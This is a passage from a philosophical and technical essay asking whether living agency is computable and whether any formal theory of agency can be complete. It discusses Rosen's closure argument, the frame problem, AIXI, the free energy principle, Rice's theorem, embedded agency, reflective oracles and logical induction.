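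If Rosen had introduced a new function to replace Φ, he would have needed another to replace that one, and so on forever. He avoided this by letting B replace Φ. The system then makes every component that does the making, although the raw materials come from outside. He called this "closure to efficient causation" and considered it the defining property of life.

It isn't obvious how a network of chemicals can act as a function that produces Φ. Rosen's solution works only if exactly one available repair function turns B into f. B and f together then determine Φ, so B in effect provides a rule for getting from f to Φ. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that replication doesn't follow from the rest of Rosen's set-up, and recommends treating closure as a postulate about living things.

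Rosen then argued that no such system is a "mechanism", his term for a system whose models can all run on a Turing machine. In his view, one can always model each of a mechanism's smallest parts and combine the models to recover the whole. In a closed system, each function exists only because of the others, so no one can separate them this way. He concluded that organisms must have models that no Turing machine can run.

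In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Chu and Ho concluded that this proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. The proof relies on a distinction between two kinds of model. An analytic model lists quantities to measure, such as a car's speed and its number of passengers. A synthetic model builds a larger system out of smaller ones. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), Chu and Ho argue that the proof depends on a crucial assumption that, for mechanisms, analysis is the exact reverse of synthesis.

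Their earlier paper gives a reason to doubt this. A modeller can improve an analytic model by adding another quantity, such as the car's fuel level, or by measuring the same quantity more precisely. A speedometer that reads to the nearest kilometre per hour instead of the nearest ten describes the car better without revealing a new part. So a series of increasingly detailed descriptions need not correspond to a division into parts.

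Rosen's defenders reject such criticisms. Aloisius Louie, who studied under him, called Chu and Ho's objections wrong and irrelevant, and pointed out that Rosen had said life was noncomputable, not that artificial life was impossible. This distinction matters for making a cell from chemicals but not for simulating one. *Closing the Loop* (2024) says that critics have often misunderstood Rosen, who never used the word "computable" in his best-known book, only "simulable". But he used "simulable" to mean that a Turing machine could evaluate the model, which is what critics took him to mean.

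### Can a program compute a circle?

People often solve circular equations, so the circularity of Rosen's equations does not by itself prevent a program from solving them, even though it would need f to get B and B to get f. Suppose that A, B, f and Φ are ordinary numbers, and that one number acts on another by multiplying it. If A is 2, the equations become B = 2f, f = ΦB and Φ = Bf. Substituting the third into the second gives f = B²f, so unless f is zero, B must be 1 or −1. If B is −1, then f is −1/2 and Φ is 1/2, and all three equations hold.

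Mossio and colleagues use a more general method, the λ-calculus (lambda calculus), which Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. It can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. Any expression in it can act as a function or as the thing a function acts on, so nothing prevents B from doing both. It also has an operator, Y, that solves circular definitions. For any expression M, applying Y gives an expression YM for which

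YM = M(YM)

If fA means "f applied to A", Rosen's equations become B = fA, f = ΦB and Φ = Bf. Substituting the first and third into the second leaves a single equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Let M be the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then becomes f = Mf, and YM is a solution. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) likewise reports that a term of the λ-calculus solves Rosen's equations. Circular dependence alone therefore doesn't make a system uncomputable.

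But a computer that tries to work out the solution YM in full never finishes, because it keeps replacing YM with a longer expression that begins with YM again. The solution in ordinary numbers can be computed immediately, but since nobody would call those numbers alive, the equations seem too weak to capture what is special about organisms. Mossio and colleagues also suspect that closure leaves out some important properties of living things, and they accept that a richer definition might create obstacles to computation.

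Rosen's equations also leave out time. The cognitive scientist Tomasz Korbak argues that a realistic account of life must include how organisms change and develop, and that Rosen's argument fails when the equations include these changes. If today's enzymes make tomorrow's chemicals, and those chemicals make the next day's enzymes, a program can calculate each day from the one before, just as ecologists calculate how foxes and rabbits affect each other's numbers.

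Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that life is not computable in one sense. Rosen required a true model to have the same structure of efficient causes as the thing it models. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes its symbols, and no program makes its own head. A simulation doesn't have to match the organism's causes, because it represents enzymes and repair functions as data that the machine rearranges. So Rosen may be right that an organism isn't a running program, but that doesn't show that a program can't reproduce its behaviour.

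Jaeger and colleagues accept that the λ-calculus can simulate Rosen's system, but reply that an organism's parts have to build one another physically. This raises what the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls the "starting problem": none of the parts can begin working until the others are there. But a new cell inherits working parts from its parent, and a simulation can begin with all its parts in place. Programmers solve a similar problem with compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions. They often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use an earlier compiler to translate it.

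The starting problem is therefore a real puzzle about the origin of life, but it is not an obstacle to simulating existing cells. Jaeger and colleagues concede that Rosen's claim about computability "seems to be missing the point". They replace it with what they consider a stronger claim, that organisms cannot be completely formalized.

### The frame problem

Their argument for this begins with the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A robot that reasons in logic needs rules about what its actions change, such as that painting a door changes the door's colour. It also needs rules about what stays the same, such as that painting the door doesn't move it or open the window. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 rules of this second kind.

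Logicians later found ways to avoid this. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each fact. For example, the door is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was red before and the action didn't paint it another colour. The programmer then needs about 1,000 rules.

Philosophers were more interested in a broader problem. Daniel Dennett (1984) imagined a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot's designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing irrelevant consequences, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while listing thousands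 of irrelevant ones.

Reiter's rules don't solve this problem, because they help only after someone has chosen the facts to keep track of. Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to pick out what matters "relevance realization", and they think every organism has it. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An organism's surroundings have an indefinite number of features that might matter to it.
2. It must pick out the ones that matter before it can apply rules to them.
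3. An algorithm can apply rules only within a frame that someone has supplied.
4. Organisms do pick out what matters.
5. So relevance realization is not an algorithm, and no algorithmic model can capture it completely.

The claim about frames is largely a definition. Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms exist in a small world "by definition", because someone has to specify the symbols and operations they use. They argue that giving a program several frames and rules for choosing among them just gives it a larger frame. By that standard, no program could pick out what matters by itself, however well it handled unfamiliar situations.

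To show that organisms are different, Jaeger and colleagues would need to establish that organisms have no such larger frame. Their example of a bacterium makes this difficult. It swims towards sugar and away from poison because its ancestors survived by doing so. Jaeger and colleagues call this an "evolved automatism" and say the bacterium has very little flexibility. Someone could equally say that its genes and chemistry supply a frame within which it responds. If a creature can get its frame from evolution and still count as realizing relevance, it isn't clear why a program couldn't get its frame from a programmer and count too.

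They answer that the bacterium has goals of its own. It must keep making itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas a program's targets come from outside. This may be a good reason to deny that today's programs are agents. But where a goal comes from doesn't determine whether a program can reproduce the resulting behaviour. If a coin-sorting machine came together by accident, it would have no designer's purpose, but an engineer could still model it the same way as a designed one.

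### Does picking out what matters lead to a regress?

Jaeger and colleagues also give arguments that don't depend on their definitions. One is that an algorithm faces an infinite regress if it treats the choice of relevant features as a problem to solve. To search for the right features, it needs a list of candidates, so it must first work out which candidates to list, which raises the same problem again. They argue that rules of thumb don't help, because an agent must already know which features matter to tell which rule fits its situation.

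The regress is a good argument against the idea that an agent chooses everything by reasoning. But bacteria avoid it by responding in ways they inherited, without first choosing which chemicals to respond to, and a program can do the same. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without having to deduce that the colour of the walls is irrelevant. So the regress affects only algorithms that need a further search to justify every choice.

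They also point out that relevant features have no property in common. Light may matter to a plant at noon but be useless to a worm underground. They compare relevance to evolutionary fitness, because no trait makes an organism fit everywhere. This is true, but a rule can take circumstances into account. No kind of chess move is good in every position, yet programs choose good moves by examining the position. Chess is a small world, so the example shows only that dependence on context is not in itself an obstacle to computation.

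They argue that the number of features may also be infinite, because the world can be divided up ever more finely. But a bacterium detects sugar with a limited number of receptor molecules, so it can't respond to every tiny difference in concentration. A model of its behaviour doesn't need to include differences the bacterium can't respond to.

Their objection to predictive processing is harder to answer. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues say the theory doesn't explain how the brain came to monitor those particular signals. The same problem appeared with Bayesian learners, because designers had to choose what the learners would observe. But Jaeger and colleagues' own explanation is a history of trial and error, and nothing in that history is obviously impossible for a program to reproduce.

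### Making, anticipating and adapting

In place of an algorithm, they describe three processes. Each has three aspects that produce and sustain one another.

The first is self-manufacture, or autopoiesis. A cell makes its own enzymes and other large molecules. These work only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, which depends on what the cell lets through its membrane. The molecules the cell makes include the channels and pumps in that membrane.

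Anticipation connects an organism's expectations, its present state, and the mechanisms through which those expectations affect what it does or senses. The expectations need not be conscious. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient behaves as if there will be more food ahead, though there may not be any.

In adaptation, an organism's goals, possible actions and opportunities change one another. A bacterium that finds sugar and poison in the same place faces an opportunity and a danger at once, and what it does next will change both. According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms cope by balancing competing strategies, such as exploring new places and exploiting known ones. Over generations, natural selection preserves the behaviour that works.

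They say that programs can mimic these processes but can't capture them completely. One reason they give is that the aspects of each process depend on one another, but mutual dependence doesn't prevent computation. People have even simulated a simple form of self-manufacture. As Chu and Ho recount, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced autopoiesis, illustrated it with a computer model. In the model, a catalyst turns particles into links, which join to form a boundary around the catalyst. A follower of Rosen could fairly object that the system doesn't make its own catalyst. But this is a gap in one model, and Jaeger and colleagues don't show that nobody could fill it.

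Another reason Jaeger and colleagues give is that organisms anticipate, whereas machines only react. They acknowledge that programs can calculate what may happen next, but say that programs do so only in pursuit of a goal someone else has set, which repeats the argument about the origin of goals. They also appeal to Kauffman's claim that nobody can list future opportunities in advance. That limits what a modeller can write down today, but it doesn't show that the process producing those opportunities is uncomputable.

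Jaeger and colleagues say that no limited being can ever define all of the world's meaning exactly. If so, no limited being has a complete model of even a glass of water. The claim then gives no special reason to think that agency is beyond formal models, although they want a sharp division between living and non-living things. A proof would need a precise test of completeness that a program could pass when modelling a glass of water but not when modelling a bacterium, and they don't provide one.

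### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith rely more directly on mathematics in Why Machines Will Never Rule the World (2023). They argue that a machine could match human intelligence only if it emulated the human brain and nervous system in software. That would require a mathematical model that could predict how the brain and nervous system behave. But the brain is a complex system, and they say no mathematical model can predict such systems accurately enough. They conclude that nobody can build such a machine.

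They describe complex systems as non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two, and non-ergodic, which means that averages over time and space lose information. They say that the errors in an approximate model grow exponentially, and that scientists can't model even turbulence, one of the simplest complex systems, well enough to calculate its flows.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they confuse two senses of "cannot". They need to prove that no method of modeling such systems could exist, just as it has been proved that no program can solve the halting problem. They only give evidence that nobody currently knows how to model them. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but the two physicists' opinion is not a proof. Rapaport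 also found the statement "complex systems are algorithmic" in a book on complex systems that they cite.

Exponential error growth makes long forecasts hard, but it doesn't make a system uncomputable. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days. A forecaster with the right equations can therefore look ten days further ahead by measuring the starting conditions to about three more decimal places. Long forecasts fail because nobody can measure that accurately, or because nobody has the right equations.

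A model also doesn't need to predict a system to behave like it. A weather simulation stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces plausible storms and sunny spells. Likewise, a simulated brain might soon do something different from the brain it was based on, while still acting like a person. Rapaport points out that a self-driving car doesn't have to be perfectly safe to drive as well as people do, and that people get by with incomplete knowledge of the world. He thinks partial models may even be necessary, because an agent that tried to take everything into account would be unable to act.

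Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more convincing about prediction. If they are right about the brain, nobody will be able to calculate everything a particular person will do, so a model of that person will be predictively incomplete in practice, as models of the weather are.

### Is every physical process computable?

Nobody has proved that living agency can be computed, either. According to the strong, or physical, Church–Turing conjecture, a Turing machine could compute every physical process, including those in organisms. Jaeger and colleagues rightly object that people often call this conjecture a principle, as if experiments had confirmed it. The original Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle the question, because it concerns what people can work out by following rules.

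Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think cognitive scientists have tacitly treated the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on what minds can do. If an organism's decisions are a series of well-defined steps, some machine can carry out the same steps. That condition is disputed, and the success of computer models doesn't prove that it holds. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands recommend looking seriously at possible non-algorithmic processes in life and cognition, but don't claim to have found one.

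They also say that an algorithmic version of the Watt governor would work much worse than the real device. So a physical process can differ in practice from a calculation that accurately describes it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, go further and argue that computation is always a description that depends on an observer, who decides what counts as a state of the system and where its boundaries lie. From this they argue that computation can't by itself produce consciousness. But a program might still model the brain, even if the brain, like the governor, is not a computer.

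Observing organisms can't settle whether living agency is computable, since some program fits any finite record of their behavior. Better evidence would be a well-tested physical theory with uncomputable consequences, and signs that cells use them. Penrose has proposed where to look for such a process, but no one has established that it occurs in the brain.

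## Can any formal model of agency be complete?

A proof that living agency can't be computed would settle this question, but there isn't one, so people can still hope for a general theory that covers bacteria, people and machines. Two theories are about that ambitious. AIXI defines how an ideal agent would act in any computable world, and the free energy principle is a claim about everything that persists.

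### What AIXI defines

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's learner from forecasting to action. In each cycle, it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called environments, are programs that give the chances of the next observation and reward, based on everything so far, including AIXI's own actions. AIXI follows a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, that maximises

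Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over every environment ν (nu). K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in that environment, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Suppose only two environments mattered, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Pulling the left lever earns 0.5 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other. Pulling the right lever earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other. The left lever's weighted reward is 0.5/8, about 0.063, and the right lever's is 0.4/8 + 0.9/32, about 0.078, so AIXI pulls the right one.

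*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", though no computer can run it. Hutter also constructed a computable version that he considers more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on computing time and program length. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls the theory "sound and complete", by which he means that it fully defines the problem of intelligence and leaves no gaps in the design of the ideal agent. He expects models of human intelligence to be messy, and accepts that consciousness may be impossible to formalize. So he isn't claiming completeness in any of the three senses that matter here, because AIXI is a standard for agents and not a description of existing ones.

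Hutter later helped undermine the word "unbiased". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied the effect of changing the programming language, or universal machine, that determines program lengths. Suppose the language gives 99% of the weight to a world that gives no reward ever again once AIXI acts. While AIXI stays idle, this world looks exactly like what it would otherwise expect. AIXI then expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from acting, so it stays idle as long as it expects more than 1% from staying idle. It never learns that acting would not end its rewards, because nothing it observes while idle is evidence against that world.

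Solomonoff's learner can recover from a bad choice of language because it observes the next digit regardless of what it predicted. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of a binary digit, a bad language could make AIXI stick to a policy that is right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

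Leike and Hutter also examined a weaker claim about AIXI, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that this is true of every policy. For any two policies, there is an environment that gives the agent full reward forever if it follows the first policy at the point where the two first differ, and no reward if it follows the second. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. Extra exploration can make an agent less dependent on the machine, but the agent must then try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

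AIXI therefore defines an agent only after someone has chosen a language, and the theory contains no rule for choosing one.

### What the free energy principle covers

The free energy principle comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) attempts a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. A thing has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside from its outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. A common example is a cell's membrane.

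The usual version of the principle also requires a non-equilibrium steady state, which *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains as a recognisable pattern that persists only because energy keeps flowing in. A candle flame is an example. Such a system spends most of its time in a few characteristic states. The surprisal of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a state the system is in 90% of the time has a surprisal of about 0.1, and one it is in 0.1% of the time has a surprisal of about 6.9. A system that keeps returning to its characteristic states therefore tends to move towards low surprisal. Free energy is never less than surprisal and is easier to work with.

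Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a set of probabilities for what is outside. An observer can therefore treat the internal state as an estimate of the outside world. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) says that anything that reaches such a steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". This claim is about how people can describe the thing, and it holds whether or not the thing has anything like a mind.

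Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive, disagree about whether they can accept this principle. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that they can't. She considers the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the supply at 400 kilovolts and itself needs electricity. If the power fails, the centre's wires and transistors survive, and it can resume its work later. A cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, fall apart without the activity they make possible. Nave objects that the principle treats a pendulum, a control centre and a person all as things that return to a stable state, and so leaves out what makes only some of them agents.

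She also argues that organisms depend on "unprestatable change in our space of possible behaviours", so no fixed equations could specify in advance the paths a living system might take. This is Kauffman's argument applied to a single organism.

Friston's supporters have a partial reply. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) apply the free energy principle to whole paths instead of states, without assuming a steady state, so a tadpole turning into a frog poses no special problem. But the paths still run through a state space that the modeller has specified, which leaves out behaviours that nobody could have listed. A complete microscopic description might include them all, as it might include every swim bladder, but someone would still have to work out which variables make up the Markov blanket.

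Nave's point about pendulums seems harder to answer. Even if the principle is true of everything that persists, it needs further conditions to distinguish agents from other things.

### Predicting an agent that does the opposite

One argument against predictive completeness involves a machine that reads a prediction of whether it will turn left or right, then turns the other way, so every prediction it reads is false.

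Predicting a probability doesn't necessarily help. The machine can turn left whenever the announced chance of a left turn is 50% or less, and right otherwise. Putnam's sequence defeats any computable predictor in the same way.

Yet this machine is easy to predict. An observer who knows it is about to read "left" can write "right" on a card and keep it hidden from the machine. The argument rules out only a correct prediction that reaches the machine before it acts. Since the argument applies even to a machine with a single switch, it doesn't show that living things are special. It also leaves open whether an outsider could have a complete model.

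An agent can't always predict its own choices. If it consults its forecast and then does something else, the forecast is wrong, however much computing power the agent has. People can behave this way, though they rarely do.

### Deciding which programs are agents

If a formal definition of agency depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, no procedure can determine for every program whether it is an agent, unless all programs meet the definition or none do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

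Suppose such a procedure existed. Assume that a program that never produces any output isn't an agent, and let A be a program that is. To find out whether some other program P ever stops, write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If P stops, Q has the same input-output behaviour as A, so it is an agent. If P runs forever, Q never produces any output, so it isn't. The procedure's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, and no general method can do that for every program. (If the definition counts the silent program as an agent, the same argument works with a program A that isn't one.)

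Rice's theorem doesn't rule out classifying particular programs or checking what a program does in its first million steps. It also applies to any other non-trivial kind of behaviour. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it correctly sorts lists, yet computer scientists have a good theory of sorting. Many definitions of agency concern how a system works inside. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. This isn't a matter of input and output alone, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to their definition.

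A similar argument rules out deductive completeness for any theory that covers all programs. Suppose such a theory had mechanically checkable proofs, never proved a falsehood, and could prove, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. Someone could then determine whether any given program stops by running it while searching through the theory's proofs, because eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. No general method can determine this for all programs, so a theory that has checkable proofs and never proves a falsehood must fail to prove, for some programs that never stop, that they never stop.

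Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, proposes undecidability as the basis of autonomy. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its immediate input, its internal logic helps generate its actions, and it both senses and changes its surroundings. Azadi argues that an autonomous agent able to pursue arbitrary goals could simulate any Turing machine, using its surroundings as the tape, so no general method could determine whether the agent will ever reach a given state.

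Azadi's proposal is interesting, but the proof has gaps. A pedestrian crossing with a timer and a button seems to meet all three conditions, yet an engineer can work out everything it will do. The undecidability comes from an extra assumption about arbitrary goals, which the opening statement of the main theorem leaves out. The proof also relies on the claim that every behavioural question about machines weaker than Turing machines is decidable, which is too strong. For example, no general method can tell whether a machine with only as much memory as its input takes up accepts any input at all.

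Undecidability also doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some questions about them are undecidable, but few people would call the grid an agent. Azadi, citing Jaeger, denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, but an idealised computer with unlimited memory would seem to satisfy the formal definition. Azadi accepts that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which no organism has.

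### An agent smaller than its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of it and is smaller than it is.

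Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she can't store a detailed model of all of it. Suppose she has 20 bits of memory and her surroundings have 40. Her memory then has about a million possible states and her surroundings about a trillion, so on average each state of her memory has to stand for about a million states of her surroundings.

This limits how much detail she can store, but it doesn't have to prevent her from knowing the laws of her world. Conway's rules, for example, are short but govern an infinite grid. Even if Emmy knew the right laws, she wouldn't know the full starting state or have the computing power to work out what follows. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the true universe is not among her hypotheses, which removes many of the guarantees that Bayesian learners rely on.

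So if a descriptively complete model must include every detail, no agent can hold such a model of a world that contains it. An outsider with enough memory could still hold a complete model of Emmy and her surroundings. People are also much smaller than the world, so this limit gives them no advantage over programs.

Emmy can get into trouble by knowing too much about herself. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. She first looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If she finds one, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. She seems bound to take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant show that if she searches for long enough she takes the $5:

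1. If there is a proof of the statement, she will find it and take the $5.
2. She will then get $5, so the first half of the statement will be true.
3. She won't take the $10, so the second half will be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. She can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever a system like hers can prove that, it can also prove the statement itself.

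So the proof exists, and she takes the $5. Every step is logically correct, but she lacks a sensible way to reason about what would happen if she did something she won't do. Making her slightly unsure of her own choice often doesn't help, because the same reasoning can still hold within the cases she considers likely.

AIXI was designed for Alexei's position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI would not be on the first one's list of environments. The list includes only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's behaviour in that way.

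Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct repair, a version called joint AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They proved that even in a simple world where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this pattern.

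The fault lies partly in Solomonoff's method, in which the probabilities of the next digit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than one because some programs get stuck. Rescaling makes them add up to one, for example by turning 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this change joint AIXI learns to predict any world in its class that doesn't involve chance. Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. So far there is a proof of failure only for the worst case, although people had usually assumed that this kind of agent fails.

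### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

The machine that does the opposite of what is predicted can be forecast consistently if its predictor is allowed to answer at random. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, describes an oracle that answers whether a machine M has a probability above p of returning 1, where M can consult the same oracle. The oracle must say yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

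Suppose a machine M asks the oracle whether M itself returns 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always says yes, M always returns 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always says no, M always returns 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle says yes half the time, M returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The paper proves that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such machines at once.

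This also helps with agents who reason about each other. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, which leads to an endless regress. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) ends this regress by giving all the players the same reflective oracle, so that each can include the others among its hypotheses. Researchers have built a version of AIXI this way, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach to embedded agents.

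The oracle restores consistency by providing less information. M still does the opposite of every answer it receives, and the oracle is right only about the long-run frequency. The rules also don't always determine what will happen. If a machine does whatever the oracle predicts it will do, either answer is correct, so someone has to choose between oracles.

No program can compute a reflective oracle either. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on one such oracle, but as with Solomonoff's forecasts, nobody can tell in general how close they are. This version of AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so an agent like Emmy couldn't carry it out. Wyeth and Hutter regard that requirement as its main limitation.

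### Betting on unproved statements

Emmy may also be unsure about pure logic, such as what a long calculation will produce. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that applying this rule only after someone proves the implication does not settle what probabilities to use before then.

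*Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. It works like a market whose prices serve as the probabilities. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if someone proves "P or Q", a $1 contract on P and a $1 contract on Q must together be worth at least $1, even if nobody has proved either statement. Even statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove can therefore have sensible prices. The prices count as good probabilities if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

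For example, if nobody can find a quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. It can also learn patterns among mathematical statements long before it could check them one by one. It can even estimate its own current probabilities accurately. A statement might, for instance, be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A price clearly below 50 cents would attract buyers and a price clearly above would attract sellers, so over time the prices of such statements approach 50 cents.

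This is a good answer to the worry that an incomplete system is no use for statements it can't prove. But the guarantee concerns only the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to be practical. And it assigns probabilities to undecidable statements without proving them, so the system remains deductively incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues claim to have captured only "a portion" of good reasoning about logic.

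### Should anyone expect a complete theory?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of what he called "realism about rationality", the view that rationality and intelligence have a simple, general theory. He argued that intelligence may be more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation. Fitness is indispensable in biology, yet nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits of an organism, because it depends on the whole body, the genes and the surroundings.

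Defenders of mathematical theories reply that biologists often study fitness with mathematics, and that a general theory can be much simpler than the things it covers, as a theory of planets is simpler than a description of the Earth. Others say they don't need realism at all. They study ideal agents because they find concepts such as "decision" and "goal" confusing, and mathematics has often cleared up such confusion.

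One exchange in this debate drew an analogy with multiplying two square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Faster methods take roughly n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, but they get more complicated as they get faster, so a sceptic might expect highly capable minds to be complicated too. A defender answered that the simple method is enough to show that the task takes a manageable amount of time, and that a theory of intelligence might establish similar facts without describing the best possible mind.

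In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes his work on the mathematics of agents. He wants to find the right concepts, such as that of an agent that accepts correction, and prove theorems about them, partly so that people can build safe AI. He considers this neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. He doesn't think he needs experiments, and compares his work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. A critic replied that most mathematics never finds a practical use, that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that researchers can test theories on people and existing AI models. Another reader answered that Turing machines and parts of Einstein's physics began with thought rather than new experiments.

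The critic seems right that proofs alone can't establish that a definition fits real agents. Someone can prove any number of theorems about AIXI without learning whether a bacterium or a person resembles it. But Altair's aim requires only concepts that apply to many agents and useful theorems about those agents, not a complete theory.

Thermodynamics is a good model for a theory like this. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. This limit holds whether the engine uses steam, petrol or a material nobody has invented yet. The theory doesn't determine what the engine is made of, how its pistons move or what people will use it for, and engineers don't count this as a failure.

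Some results about agents are general in this way. The limit on errors compared with the best expert holds for data from any source. Any machine that reads a prediction of its behavior and does the opposite makes that prediction false, regardless of what the machine is made of. So a theory of agency can be useful even though the arguments from halting and from size rule out completeness in the strictest senses.

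An engineer can measure an engine's temperatures without knowing how it works, and different thermometers agree, but there is no comparable measure of agency. Leike and Hutter showed that the score AIXI maximises can rank doing nothing close to the top, depending on the choice of universal Turing machine. Thermodynamics is also easier to test. An engine that turned half its heat into work between those two temperatures would refute it, whereas it is much harder to name an observation of a living thing that would refute the free energy principle.

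## Do algorithms find things their designers did not foresee?

Kauffman's argument about screwdrivers is easier to test because it led to a prediction. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody can list an object's uses in advance, so algorithms can't find or exploit new ones and only organisms can. They conclude that engineers can't build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, out of algorithms.

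The inference from "no list" to "no algorithm" could be wrong even if the prediction that machines will fail to exploit new uses came true.

### From "no list" to "no algorithm"

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. If its programmers had told it that hard, sharp corners break coconuts, it could deduce what to do, but the use would not be new. Without that rule, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to treat this as more relevant than the block's ability to slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps, nothing shows the robot that it is getting closer, so success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

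A robot that opens a coconut with a block by luck has still used the block in a way that nobody listed. To do this, it needs some way of producing actions and a test for whether the nut is open. Similarly, nobody can list all the prime numbers, yet a short program can recognise any of them. Roli and colleagues could answer that a definition settles which numbers are prime, whereas nothing settles what counts as a use. But for a given goal, a test such as "the coconut is open" settles whether any method counts, including methods nobody has thought of.

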